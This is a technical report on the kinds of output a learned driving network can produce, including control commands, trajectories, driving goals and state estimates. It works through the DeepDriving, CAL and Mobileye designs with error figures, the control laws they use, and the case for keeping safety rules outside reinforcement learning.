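# Interpretable output interfaces for learned vehicle controllers

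## What a learned driving system can output

A learned driving system is software that uses a neural network, trained on recorded or simulated driving, to do some or all of the work of turning sensor readings into the motion of a car. The sensors are usually cameras, sometimes with radar or lidar (a scanner that measures distance by laser). Some networks output the steering angle. Others output quantities that a person can read, such as the distance to the car in front or the speed the car should hold, and other software turns those into steering and braking. An interpretable output interface is a set of readable quantities that the network passes to the other software. Engineers like these interfaces because they can inspect the quantities and test them against rules. However, a short list of named quantities may leave out information that a good driver would use.

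### One scene, four outputs

A car with a learned controller is travelling at 110 km/h in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, 50 metres behind a van doing 90 km/h. It will reach the van in nine seconds unless it brakes or changes lanes. The kind of output the network produces determines how much of that manoeuvre the network works out and how much an engineer has specified in advance.

A network can output a control command many times a second, giving a steering value and perhaps throttle and brake, which leaves very little for other software to do. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that a small feedback routine is still needed to convert a desired steering angle and speed into steering torque and pedal signals. Engineers write that routine, and it contains no judgement about traffic. Any decision about the van is made inside the network,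 and one command does not reveal it, because "one degree left" fits both the start of an overtake and a gentle bend.

A trajectory shows more because it lists the car's planned positions for the next few seconds, with a time for each. A person can see from it whether the car is about to move into the left lane or settle in behind a van. A downstream controller, usually hand-written, then works out the steering and pedal signals that will keep the car on that path. This conversion takes real work. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that the same steering angle leads to different paths depending on the car's dynamics and geometry, the road surface and its sideways slope. Partly for that reason, they changed their lane-keeping network's output from steering to a planned path.

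A driving goal is a coarser output, such as "hold 90 km/h in this lane" or "left lane, 115 km/h". The network chooses the lane and speed. Engineers write the planner that determines the path between lanes and how hard to brake, and the controller that carries out the plan.

A network that outputs state estimates makes no driving decisions. It estimates that the van is 50 metres away, the heading error is zero, the lane markings are 1.7 metres off on either side, and the nearest car in the left lane is 80 metres ahead. Hand-written rules must then decide whether to brake or pass, and set a speed, a path and finally the commands. In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) built a system of this kind at Princeton University and drove it in a racing video game. The programmers' rules set its driving goals, which are a target lane and a desired speed that falls as the car ahead gets closer.

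### Estimates and goals

The estimate that the van is 50 metres away can be checked by measuring the distance with a lidar, and the error can be given in metres. Chen and colleagues took the true distances from the game engine, and from labelled laser scans for real roads, so they could report the network's average error.

A target speed of 90 km/h can't be checked against a measured correct value, because staying behind a van and passing it can both be good driving. People can judge the choice by whether it was legal, safe or comfortable, or by whether a human driver did the same.

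Trajectories, like goals, are a matter of choice, even though engineers speak of "ground truth" trajectories. Engineers can choose a different target path for the same scene, but they can't choose a different distance to a van. At NVIDIA, Bojarski and colleagues first trained their network to reproduce the line that the human driver had taken. Combined with their method of altering the training images, this gave poor driving on the road, so they switched to the centreline of the lane as marked by human labellers. Drivers in their data typically strayed from the centre with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, so the switch moved the "ground truth" sideways by roughly that much.

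An estimate and a goal can have the same units. An output of 110 km/h may be the speed the car has or the speed it should have, and 30 centimetres left of centre may be a cross-track error or an instruction to give a lorry more room. When the car does something wrong, someone reading the log has to check whether an estimate was correct or whether a goal was a sensible choice.

### Bottlenecks and side outputs

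It also matters whether the car's motion depends on the readable quantity. Two designs can put the same number on the same screen:

```
Bottleneck interface
  camera → network → gap, heading error → controller → steering, brake

Side output
  camera → network → trajectory → controller → steering, brake
              └────→ gap, lane boundaries → screen or log
```

In the upper design everything the network contributes to the car's motion passes through the gap and the heading error. *DeepDriving* works this way. Its network outputs 13 numbers, and the controller sees those and the car's own speed, and nothing else of the scene. If the car runs up behind the van, the log will show either a wrong distance or a bad rule. In the lower design an engineer could cut the branch to the screen and the car would drive exactly as before. The displayed gap may be correct while the trajectory runs into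 the van, or badly wrong while the trajectory is fine. (The trajectory in that design is itself a bottleneck, if the controller receives nothing else from the network.)

Engineers add side outputs partly to improve training. The branches share most of the network's layers, and Tampuu and colleagues report that learning several tasks together produces a more robust driving model. They also see some diagnostic value in side outputs. If the branch that should detect a van fails, the shared layers may never have represented the van, and the driving branch may have failed for the same reason, though this is only a hint. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, distinguish extra tasks used only in training, which engineers remove before deployment, from extra outputs that remain visible while the car drives. Only the outputs that remain are useful to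 someone inspecting the car.

The same quantity can be a side output in one system and a bottleneck in another. NVIDIA's network outputs lane boundaries as a side output, alongside its planned line. Bojarski and colleagues mention that other companies can plan their own trajectories from these boundaries, which would be a bottleneck in a car whose planner took nothing else from the network.

### Steering networks and the Princeton objections

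The control command is the oldest of these outputs. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network at Carnegie Mellon University with 29 hidden units, which took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarser laser range image as input. Each of its 45 output units stood for one curvature, from sharp left to sharp right, and the vehicle followed the curvature whose unit had the highest activation. After training on 1,200 artificial road images, the network steered a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

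In 2015, Chen and colleagues at Princeton sorted existing work on automated driving into two paradigms and proposed a third. In *mediated perception*, the software recognises lanes, signs, cars and pedestrians, assembles them into a model of the surroundings, and uses that model to decide what to do. Most industrial systems worked this way at the time. In *behaviour reflex*, the approach ALVINN used, the network maps an image directly to a driving action. Their proposal, *direct perception*, falls between the two. The network estimates a few affordance indicators, which are quantities chosen because they bear directly on what the car can do next, and a simple controller acts on them.

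One objection to behaviour reflex, in which a network maps images directly to driving actions, is that people act differently in near-identical scenes. Behind a slow van, one driver follows, another passes on the left and a third passes on the right, so the training data contain different actions for almost the same image. A network that minimises squared error does best by outputting the average of those actions, and the average of left and right is straight on, into the van. A network that outputs the distance to the van avoids this problem, because the distance in a given image is the same whatever the driver does next.

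They also complained that single commands are too low-level. An overtake is a long series of slight steering commands, first one way and then the other, and you can't tell from any one of them that the car is overtaking.

Finally, they thought the steering angle might be too weak a training signal. With only one number per image, the network has to learn that the van is relevant and the trees are not.

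The objection about conflicting drivers is sound, but it applies to any network that must give a single answer about what to do. Guan and colleagues raise it against networks that output one trajectory, so making the output readable does not remove the problem. The objection to low-level commands has less force against trajectories, because an overtake is recognizable in a few seconds of planned motion.

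Within a year, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) seriously tested the supervision objection in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They collected about 72 hours of human driving and trained a network of about 250,000 parameters on recordings from it. The network's only output was 1/*r*, the inverse of the turning radius, which passes smoothly through zero when the road is straight and does not depend on the car's geometry. The outline of an unpaved road was plainly visible in the network's early layers, so the network had learned to detect it from steering alone, without any labelled road edges.

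A network that outputs only steering can work, at least for following a road. The NVIDIA group trained theirs only on recordings in which the driver was staying in lane, and in the first road tests the car's adaptive cruise control managed the speed. Behind a slower van, the network would have held the lane while the cruise control braked. Its training data included no overtaking, so it did not have to learn from a mix of drivers who braked and drivers who overtook. Chen and colleagues tried a steering network that followed empty tracks easily but often hit the car ahead when they trained and tested it in traffic. It had about 80,000 training images, compared with 484,815 for their own system, so a lack of data may explain some of the failures.

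### What "end-to-end" means now

An end-to-end driving model can have a readable output, such as a trajectory. The survey *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) defines end-to-end driving as a mapping from sensory input directly to driving actions such as a steering angle, which leaves almost nothing readable. Usage has since changed. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) describes end-to-end systems as mapping raw sensor inputs to continuous vehicle trajectories. Guan and colleagues call the term "increasingly overloaded" and describe trajectories as the dominant interface in research.

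Guan and colleagues use "end-to-end" even more broadly and include *DeepDriving*. That seems too broad, because the network was trained to reduce errors in the 13 indicators, not errors in the driving itself. In this report, an end-to-end model is trained as a whole from sensor data to a driving output, either a control command or a trajectory, so *DeepDriving* does not qualify.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

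In an open-loop test, engineers feed a recorded drive to the network and compare each output with what the human driver did, without using the outputs to control a car. In a closed-loop test, the outputs steer a real or simulated car, so they affect what the camera records next.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results for the van. If the recorded driver stayed behind it and the network proposes to pass, an open-loop test counts an error, though passing may have been acceptable. A network that steers a fraction of a degree too far left will look excellent frame by frame, but in closed loop it will drift towards the next lane, into views that no careful driver recorded. Bojarski and colleagues dealt with this in 2016 by building a closed-loop simulator from recorded video, shifting each frame to show what the camera would have captured from where the network had steered.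 Whenever the simulated car was more than a metre off centre, they counted an intervention and moved it back.

They then tested the system on the road and reported that on a typical drive the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns. If each takeover lasts six seconds, as they assumed in simulation, that means about one takeover every five minutes. They also drove ten miles (16 kilometres) of the Garden State Parkway without any intervention, but the group later reported that early versions needed an intervention about every 10 kilometres on that road.

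*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop scores. Across seven methods, the distance between planned and recorded trajectory had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score, which is indistinguishable from no correlation with so few methods. For an open-loop score that checks the planned trajectory for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, the correlation across eight methods was 0.90. The samples are tiny and overlap only in part, so the second figure in particular may not hold up. Still, it makes sense that the second score would do better, because checking a planned trajectory's likely consequences is a better test than comparing it with one human's choice.

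State estimates are easier to test open-loop, because a true distance exists for every frame. But a small average error on recorded drives is weak evidence that the estimates will be accurate from half a metre off centre, where a drifting car would need them most. A closed-loop test always evaluates the network together with its downstream controller, and Guan and colleagues warn that the choice of controller can hide the network's weaknesses.

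### Reading an output and explaining it

Anyone looking at the screen can see that the trajectory bends left and the car passes the van. The trajectory does not show whether it bends left because of the van, because of a shadow, or because drivers on that stretch of road usually moved left. Tampuu and colleagues note more generally that one can display the planned route and still not know how the system arrived at it.

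A side output, such as a correct "van, 50 metres" on the display, proves that the network's layers contain information about the van, but not that the part choosing the trajectory used it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) criticises existing models because neither side outputs nor reasons given in text identify the internal features the planner used. Finding those features takes a separate analysis of the network. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) attempts one by breaking the network's internal activity into concepts a person can recognise and tracing their influence on the score of each candidate trajectory.

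A bottleneck of state estimates makes some of the car's behaviour explainable without tools for examining the network's internals. If the car brakes, an engineer can see that the estimated gap to the van ahead fell to 20 metres and that a rule, which anyone can look up, lowered the target speed. But if the van was actually 50 metres away, the engineer has to look inside the network to find out why it output 20.

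## Networks that estimate distances and angles for a fixed controller

In a direct perception system, engineers write the controller by hand, and training improves only the network's estimates. The controller is only a few lines of arithmetic, so one can calculate how an error of a few metres in an estimate affects the car's speed or steering. *DeepDriving* is a good system to try this on because Chen and colleagues published both their formulas and the size of their network's errors.

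### The 13 indicators

Chen and colleagues reduced motorway driving to two activities: following the centre of a lane, and changing lanes or slowing down for a car in front. For these, the controller needs information about the current lane and the lanes on either side. One indicator, the heading error, always applies. Seven more apply while the car is in a lane, and another five while it is on a lane marking.

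The network uses two sets of indicators to handle lane changes. As the car moves left, its distance to the left marking of its current lane falls to zero. With only one set, the indicator would then jump by three or four metres between one image and the next, because the new lane's left marking is a full lane width away. The "on marking" system uses the marking under the car as the reference, so its distance changes gradually as the car crosses. The two systems overlap for part of the manoeuvre to smooth the handover. Indicators that don't apply, including those for a lane that doesn't exist, switch to an inactive state.

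The table gives the network's average mistake for each indicator, over 8,639 test images from three tracks outside the training set. (The heading error is itself an angle between car and road. The 0.033 radians in the first row, just under two degrees, is the average mistake in estimating that angle.)

| Active | Indicator | Average mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Heading error | 0.033 rad |
| In lane | Left marking of the left lane | 0.188 m |
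| In lane | Left marking of the current lane | 0.155 m |
| In lane | Right marking of the current lane | 0.159 m |
| In lane | Right marking of the right lane | 0.183 m |
| In lane | Car ahead, left lane | 5.085 m |
| In lane | Car ahead, current lane | 4.738 m |
| In lane | Car ahead, right lane | 7.983 m |
| On marking | Marking to the left | 0.316 m |
| On marking | Marking under the car | 0.308 m |
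| On marking | Marking to the right | 0.294 m |
| On marking | Car ahead, left | 8.784 m |
| On marking | Car ahead, right | 10.740 m |

The network's average error was about 16 centimetres for the position of the current lane's markings and nearly five metres for the distance to the car ahead, counting only cars between 2 and 50 metres away. Chen and colleagues describe the car distances as reliable up to 30 metres and noisier from 30 to 60. In their 280 by 210 pixel images, a car more than 30 metres ahead is a tiny spot. They argue that 30 metres is enough because their car never exceeded 72 km/h. This is roughly right but leaves little margin. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop from 72 km/h and 58 metres from 110 km/h.

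The 484,815 training images came from 12 hours of human driving in TORCS, an open-source racing game, on seven tracks with 22 models of traffic car and more than 30 road textures. The driver left the road and hit other cars on purpose, to collect what Chen and colleagues call more effective training samples. The distance to a lane marking is a correct label however badly the person drives, so the network can learn from these recordings. A network trained to copy the driver's steering could not use them as freely, because it would learn to leave the road too.

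### The steering and speed laws

The controller runs ten times a second. Its steering law is

```
steerCmd = C × (angle − dist_center / road_width)
```

where *angle* is the heading error, *dist_center* is the cross-track error measured from the centre of the lane, and *C* is a coefficient that varies with driving conditions. Take a road 12 metres wide and a car 1.2 metres off the centre line. The bracket is zero when the car points 0.1 radians (nearly six degrees) back towards the line, so the law turns the car to that angle and then reduces the angle as the car gets closer.

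By the same arithmetic, if the network always estimated the heading angle 0.033 radians too high, the car would settle 40 centimetres to one side on this road, where the second term cancels the error. An error that changes sign from image to image does much less harm, because the controller keeps correcting. Chen and colleagues report that scattered wrong estimates did not stop the car from driving smoothly.

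To change lanes, the controller puts the centre line of the new lane into the same formula. When the car closes in on another one, the controller checks the left lane first, then the right, and slows down if neither is free. The camera faces forwards, so the network can't detect cars coming up from behind. Instead, the programmers used a timer that counts the lane as free once enough time has passed since their car overtook another. This assumes that their car is faster than all the traffic, which would be dangerous on a real motorway.

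The target speed starts at 72 km/h and drops in bends. Behind another car it follows a car-following law from traffic theory,

```
v = v_max × (1 − exp(−(c / v_max) × dist − d))
```

in which *dist* is the gap, *v_max* is the highest allowed speed, and *c* and *d* are constants that the engineer sets. With a large gap the exponential vanishes and the car drives at *v_max*. As the gap closes, the speed falls, to a full stop if necessary.

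### What a distance mistake does to the speed

Chen and colleagues don't give their values for *c* and *d*. For illustration, let *v_max* be 20 m/s (72 km/h), *c* be 1 per second and *d* be zero. At a true gap of 30 metres the law gives

20 × (1 − exp(−30/20)) = 15.5 m/s.

If the network underestimates the gap by its average error of 4.738 metres, the target speed is 14.3 m/s. If it overestimates the gap by the same amount, the target speed is 16.5 m/s. So a 16% error in distance changes the target speed by 6 to 8%.

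The same error matters more at shorter distances. At a true gap of 10 metres, the correct target speed is 7.9 m/s, but underestimating the gap by 4.738 metres gives 4.6 m/s and overestimating it by the same amount gives 10.4 m/s. At 50 metres, the curve is so flat that even a 10-metre error changes the target by only about 1 m/s. This helps *DeepDriving*, because its estimates are least accurate at long range.

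A constant error in the distance estimate also shifts the following distance. Behind a car travelling at a steady 15.5 m/s, the controller settles when the estimated gap is 30 metres. If the estimate is always 4.7 metres too long, the true gap will be 25.3 metres, but the log will show 30.

### Real images and the steering network

Chen and colleagues also tested the approach on real images, but did not use it to drive a real car. They could judge the results on smartphone video only by eye, and found the lane estimates good and the car estimates slightly noisier. To measure accuracy, they used KITTI, a set of recordings from European towns with true distances from lidar. Most KITTI images contain no lane markings, so they trained new networks to output the position of the nearest car ahead, to the left and to the right.

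On 2,200 test images, the networks' estimates of car positions were off by 6.3 metres on average. A conventional detector, which drew a box around each car and projected its lower edge onto the ground, was off by the same amount. When Chen and colleagues stopped penalising detections of cars that weren't there, the networks' average error fell to 4.7 metres and the detector's to 5.3. They concluded that the approach generalises well to real images. The results show that a network can match a 2015 detector without drawing boxes, but a six-metre error is large in a town.

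The comparison with a network that maps images to steering is weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues call that network's path in traffic erratic and refer readers to a video, but they don't report how often it collided or how far their own system drove "without any collision". The steering network also had a smaller training set, and their own results suggest how much that matters. When they trained the indicator network on 86,564 images instead of the full set, its average error in the distance to the car ahead rose from 4.7 to 8.6 metres.

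### Why relative speed needs its own output

None of the 13 indicators is a speed, so at a gap of 30 metres the car-following law sets the car's speed to 15.5 m/s whether the van in front is pulling away or standing still. With the constants above, approaching a stationary van would require braking that peaks at 5 m/s² when the van is 14 metres away. A controller that also received the closing speed could start braking earlier and brake less hard.

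Subtracting successive distance estimates gives a closing speed, but it greatly amplifies small errors. Suppose the true gap to the van is a constant 30 metres and the network, running at 10 Hz, outputs 30.5 and then 29.5. Each estimate is wrong by only half a metre, but the gap appears to shrink by one metre in a tenth of a second, so the van seems to be approaching at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. Two estimates that were both 4.7 metres too long would give the correct speed, because equal errors cancel. The average distance error is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of speeds calculated this way.

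Comparing readings one second apart would cut the false speed from 10 m/s to 1 m/s, but it would add delay. If the van brakes at 6 m/s² during that second, its speed drops by 6 m/s, but its average speed over the second is only 3 m/s below its starting speed.

A network can instead learn relative speed from a sequence of images. *Camera-based vehicle velocity estimation from monocular video* (Kampelmühler, Müller and Feichtenhofer, 2018) describes the winning entry in a 2017 competition with 1,074 two-second motorway clips and speed labels from lidar and radar. The software tracks the box around a car through 40 frames, and a small network estimates the car's relative speed from changes in the box's position and size. Its average error was 1.12 m/s. In validation tests, the typical error was about 1 m/s for cars up to 45 metres away and nearly twice that for cars further away. Adding estimates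 of depth and image motion improved the results for nearby cars but made little difference for distant ones.

A person can inspect the track of boxes directly. McCraith, Neumann and Vedaldi (2021) defend a similar two-step design on these grounds in *Real Time Monocular Vehicle Velocity Estimation using Synthetic Data*. The design also let them generate artificial box tracks as extra training data without rendering images. Other systems combine the two sources of information. *End-to-end Learning for Inter-Vehicle Distance and Relative Velocity Estimation in ADAS* (2020) gives the network image motion, tracked boxes and distance features. *Estimation of Vehicular Velocity based on Non-Intrusive stereo camera* (2023) keeps the differenced speeds but feeds up to 18 past values into a regression model, along with the car's own speed and steering angle.

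### Conditional Affordance Learning

*DeepDriving* had no junctions, traffic lights or pedestrians. *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* (Sauer, Savinov and Geiger, 2018) applied direct perception in the simulated towns of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its network, CAL, has six outputs. Three are familiar: the heading error, the distance to the centreline and the gap to the vehicle ahead. The other three are whether there is a red light, which speed sign is in view (30, 60, 90 or none), and whether an obstacle is so close that the car must make a "hazard stop".

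At a junction, "distance to the centreline" has up to three correct values, one for each way the car might go. A route planner supplies the command "left", "right" or "straight". The network has a separate group of output units for each command, and only the selected group produces the heading error and centreline distance. During training, each image trains only the group for its command. Sauer and colleagues considered outputting all three sets and letting the controller choose, but the turning lanes leave the camera's view when the car goes straight on. Once the car has crossed the junction, its distance from a turn it did not take is not well defined. The outputs are still state estimates, but they describe a line that the planner has chosen, so after a wrong command the log could contain an accurate distance to the wrong lane.

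The hazard stop is an estimate, although its name sounds like a driving goal. Its label is true whenever a car or pedestrian is inside a rectangle four metres wide that reaches 8.2 metres ahead of the front axle. Sauer and colleagues kept the rectangle short so that the car would make an emergency stop only when it could not otherwise avoid a crash. Whether 8.2 metres is enough depends on speed. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs two metres to stop from 20 km/h and 17 from 60 km/h, and no other output covers pedestrians further away.

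The controller is in one of five states. In ascending order of priority they are cruising, following, over the speed limit, red light and hazard stop. Following uses nearly the same speed law as *DeepDriving*. The controller applies full braking when the network gives a hazard a probability above 0.7, whereas a red light needs 0.9, because the higher threshold reduced false alarms. For steering, Sauer and colleagues took the rule of Stanley, the robot car that won the DARPA Grand Challenge, an American race for driverless vehicles:

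```
steering angle = heading error + arctan(k × cross-track error / speed)
```

The controller has an added damping term to reduce swaying. Dividing by speed makes the correction gentler at higher speeds. With *k* set to 1 per second, being half a metre off the line adds 5.7 degrees of steering at 5 m/s and 1.4 degrees at 20 m/s.

They compared CAL with three other systems. The first was a modular pipeline with separate perception, planning and control. The second was conditional imitation learning, an end-to-end model that receives the same directions as CAL and outputs control commands. The third was a reinforcement learning agent, trained by trial and error, which they did not consider state of the art. The table shows the percentage of trips each system completed on the hardest task, driving through town among cars and pedestrians.

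| Conditions | Modular pipeline | Imitation | Reinforcement | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 77 | 83 | 7 | 83 |
| New weather | 89 | 82 | 2 | 82 |
| New town | 24 | 38 | 2 | 64 |
| New town and new weather | 44 | 42 | 4 | 64 |

In the town it had trained in, CAL was no better than imitation. Its advantage was in the new town, where 64 against 38 gives the "68%" improvement that Sauer and colleagues advertise. In that town it also drove 26 kilometres per collision with a pedestrian, against 2.6 for the best of the other systems. It was less good at staying on the road: it hit a static object every 360 metres, slightly more often than the modular pipeline. (Sliding along a railing could add several collisions to the count.)

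In the new town, CAL did worse than imitation learning on only one task, driving straight in familiar weather, and its readable outputs made the cause easy to find. In one weather condition, trees cast shadows across the road, which made the network misjudge the car's distance to the centreline, and the car drifted off the street. But a shadow helped in one scene, where the network assigned a high probability to a hazard stop when only a pedestrian's shadow was visible.

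### Where the labels come from

A network that copies steering can use the driver's recorded steering as its training labels. The main drawback of training a network to estimate distances and angles instead is that a person or some other source must supply the true values for every training image.

A simulator can supply these labels with little effort. CARLA provides the position of every car, pedestrian and traffic light, and Sauer and colleagues wrote code to convert these positions into their six quantities for about 240,000 images. In a tenth of the training episodes, they also set the gap to the car in front to zero, which made their controller run into it and produced examples of hazards that would never occur in careful driving.

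On real roads, maps can provide some of the labels. For *Learning from Maps* (2016), Seff and Xiao, who had both worked on *DeepDriving*, downloaded a million Google Street View panoramas from the San Francisco Bay Area and matched each to the nearest road in OpenStreetMap, a map maintained by volunteers. The map provided labels such as the distance to the next junction, the speed limit and the number of lanes. They got heading labels by cropping each panorama at a known angle to the road, and no person checked any of the labels.

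Networks trained on an initial 150,000 panoramas estimated the distance to a junction with an average error of 4.3 metres, compared with 7.8 metres for two human volunteers on the same images. For heading, the average errors were 9.2 and 10.7 degrees. The volunteers were better at counting lanes and at noticing that the car was facing the wrong way. However, human performance is not a high standard for estimating angles. In *DeepDriving*'s steering law, a constant 9.2-degree error would hold the car almost two metres off centre on a 12-metre road. Seff and Xiao intended their networks for a less demanding use, as a backup to check detailed maps against what the camera shows.

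Their labels contain some systematic mistakes. A picture taken under a bridge may get the attributes of the road on top. A road marked as having a cycle lane may have one for only part of its length. Sun, Uwabeza Vianney and Cao (2019), in *Affordance Learning In Direct Perception for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the method around Waterloo in Canada and found further mistakes, such as where roadworks had changed the number of lanes. Their heading labels assume that Google's car was pointing straight along its lane. A network trained only on Waterloo images had an average heading error of 13.4 degrees on San Francisco images, which fell to 5.9 degrees with training on both places.

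One of Seff and Xiao's examples can be read as either an estimate or a goal. For a two-way road with a single lane in each direction, the network output a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h), while the map listed 50 mph. The output is wrong as an estimate of the legal limit, but Seff and Xiao suggest that it could serve as a recommendation, since most roads that look like this one have lower limits.

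Maps also leave out moving objects, so they can't be used to label the distance to another vehicle, such as a van. On real roads, those labels still have to come from lidar, radar or human labellers.

### Later results

CAL soon lost its lead. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) introduced NoCrash, a CARLA benchmark in which any serious collision ends the trip as a failure. In the earlier tests, a car could hit something and still succeed. In a new town with new weather and regular traffic, CAL completed 14% of trips, while CILRS, an improved end-to-end model that outputs control commands, completed 56%. Without traffic, the figures were 25% and 90%, so traffic can't have been CAL's main problem. CAL often hit static objects in the original tests, which suggests that it kept its lane poorly on unfamiliar streets.

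This could mean that six numbers are too few, or that the network estimated them badly. In *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence that poor estimation was the problem. They used only four indicators: a pedestrian within 10 metres, a vehicle within 10 metres, a red light, and the heading error. Before training the network to estimate these, they trained most of it to predict an expert driver's actions, which needs no labels beyond the recorded controls. The resulting network completed 61% of trips in regular traffic in the new town, compared with 37% without the first stage and 49% for CILRS. It ran 8% of red lights, compared with 64% for CILRS. The CILRS results came from an older and easier version of the simulator, so the comparison probably understates the gain.

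The first stage also reduced the number of labels needed, but only on familiar streets. With 20 hours of unlabelled driving and half an hour of labelled driving, the car completed 93% of trips in regular traffic in the training town but only 12% in the new one. All the labels came from the simulator, so the experiment did not test the effect of labelling mistakes. Learning by Cheating, an end-to-end system that learned from a teacher network with much more detailed labels, still did much better in the new town, completing 94% of trips.

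*Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) replaces the controller's hand-written rules with a policy learned by trial and error, and reports much higher success on NoCrash than CAL or CILRS. An agent that received only the indicators did better than one that also received image features. The comparisons with CAL and CILRS are between whole systems, so they don't show how much of CAL's trouble came from its controller. Using a learned policy also removes the few lines of arithmetic that made it possible to trace how an error in estimated distance affected the car's speed.

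The short list of numbers has since become less common. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Detrive*, which itself uses waypoints, that industry and researchers have adopted the idea mainly as a bird's-eye view, in which the network draws the surrounding traffic as seen from above.

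## Networks that choose a target speed, lane position and right of way

In *DeepDriving*, a network measured the road and the programmers' rules decided whether to pass a slower car. Alternatively, a network can decide whether to pass, and a hand-written planner can calculate where the car should be every tenth of a second. The network's output is then a driving goal, which engineers cannot check against lidar measurements.

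*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) describes a design of this kind from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. A learned policy takes in state estimates, such as the lane geometry and the position, speed and heading of nearby cars, and outputs a set of goals called "Desires" for speed, lane position and right of way. A planner that involves no learning then searches for the trajectory that fits the Desires best without breaking fixed safety rules. The Desires form a bottleneck interface between the policy and the planner. Because the policy's input is also readable, an engineer can check the state estimates and judge the goals separately.

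### From Desires to a trajectory

For a busy merge, the set of possible Desires is

```
D = [0, v_max] × L × {g, t, o}^n
```

Each choice from *D* contains a target speed between zero and *v_max*, a lateral position from *L* = {1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4}, and a label for each of the *n* other vehicles. In *L*, whole numbers are lane centres and halves are the boundaries between lanes. The labels mean "give way", "take way" and "keep an offset distance". For the slow van on the motorway, with lanes numbered from the right, the network could choose 115 km/h, position 3, "keep an offset distance" (*o*) for the van and "give way" (*g*) for the car already in the left lane.

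The labels are goals, although Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors call them a classification of the other vehicles. "Give way" is a decision about which car should pass a point first, and it can be a bad decision even if every measurement is right.

The planner represents a trajectory as ten points, 0.1 seconds apart, and gives it a cost for each Desire:

| Desire | Cost of a trajectory |
|---|---|
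| Target speed *v* | Sum over the nine intervals of (*v* − distance covered / *τ*)² |
| Lateral position *l* | Sum over the ten points of the distance from *l* |
| Give way | [*τ*(*j* − *i*) + 0.5]₊ |
| Take way | [*τ*(*i* − *j*) + 0.5]₊ |
| Keep an offset | A penalty based on the distance between the two trajectories |

Here *τ* is 0.1 seconds, *i* is the first step at which the automated car comes close to the other car's predicted trajectory, and *j* is the step at which the other car reaches that place. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero.

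Suppose the other car reaches the crossing point at step 6 and the automated car reaches it at step 8, 0.2 seconds later. The give-way cost is 0.1 × (6 − 8) + 0.5 = 0.3, which is how far the 0.2-second gap falls short of the required half second. Under the label "take way", the same trajectory would cost 0.7, because the automated car would have to arrive 0.7 seconds sooner to pass half a second ahead of the other car.

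The planner multiplies each cost by a weight, adds them up and picks the trajectory with the lowest total. Its choice depends heavily on the weights. Driving 0.2 m/s below the target speed for the whole second gives a speed cost of 9 × 0.2² = 0.36, which is more than the give-way cost in the example. With equal weights, the planner would not slow the car by even 0.2 m/s to restore the margin unless the network also lowered the target speed. An engineer who reads "give way" in the log therefore can't assume that the car gave way by the full half second.

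The planner can't trade the safety rules against the Desires in this way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give two examples of these hard constraints: no point of the trajectory may lie off the roadway, and none may be close to another vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same time. The planner may merely penalize a trajectory with a margin of 0.2 seconds, but it must reject one with a margin of zero, whatever the network has chosen.

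These two rules are not enough to keep a fast car safe if the planner looks only one second ahead. At 110 km/h the ten points reach about 31 metres, but braking to a stop at 8 m/s² takes 58 metres. A stationary car 45 metres away would break neither rule, although a collision might already be unavoidable. The car would depend on the learned policy to have slowed it earlier. A year later, the same researchers addressed this problem with rules for the next moment, designed to keep a safe response available at all future times.

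### Why the safety rules stay outside the learning

The case for hand-written constraints is based on a calculation about rare events. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise its expected reward, which is estimated by averaging over many runs. Suppose a run earns −*r* if it has an accident and between −1 and 1 otherwise. If accidents occur with probability *p*, they contribute −*pr* to the expected reward.

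If the probability of an accident, *p*, is one in a billion and the penalty for one, *r*, is a million, the expected penalty *pr* is only 0.001. A policy that caused accidents at this rate would score better than a perfectly safe one if it also completed slightly more overtakes. To make accidents count, the engineer must set a penalty much larger than 1/*p*. With *r* = 10^10, *pr* is 10, which outweighs anything the car can gain in an ordinary run.

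But the large penalty makes the reward extremely noisy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that

```
Var[R] ≥ p r² − (p r + 1 − p)² ≈ p r²
```

which for these numbers is 10^−9 × 10^20 = 10^11. The error in an average over *N* runs is typically the square root of 10^11/*N*, so reducing it to 1 takes 10^11 runs. Their merging task lasts about 25 seconds, which makes that some 80,000 years of driving. Even the first accident would appear only once in about 800 years. Estimating the direction in which to adjust the policy is harder still.

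The calculation is correct, but it applies to a learner that averages over runs as they naturally occur and gets its only safety signal from accidents. Engineers can base the reward on something more frequent. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) penalises the simulated car at every step where it is too close to the car ahead or too far behind it. Because the learner gets this signal often, the penalty does not need to be enormous. But the learner then minimises bad gaps, and a low rate of bad gaps does not establish an accident rate of one in a billion. A hand-written rule still overrides the network when a collision threatens. In *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a short-horizon safety check already restricts which actions the learner can try during training, and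 standard feedback controllers carry out the learner's decisions.

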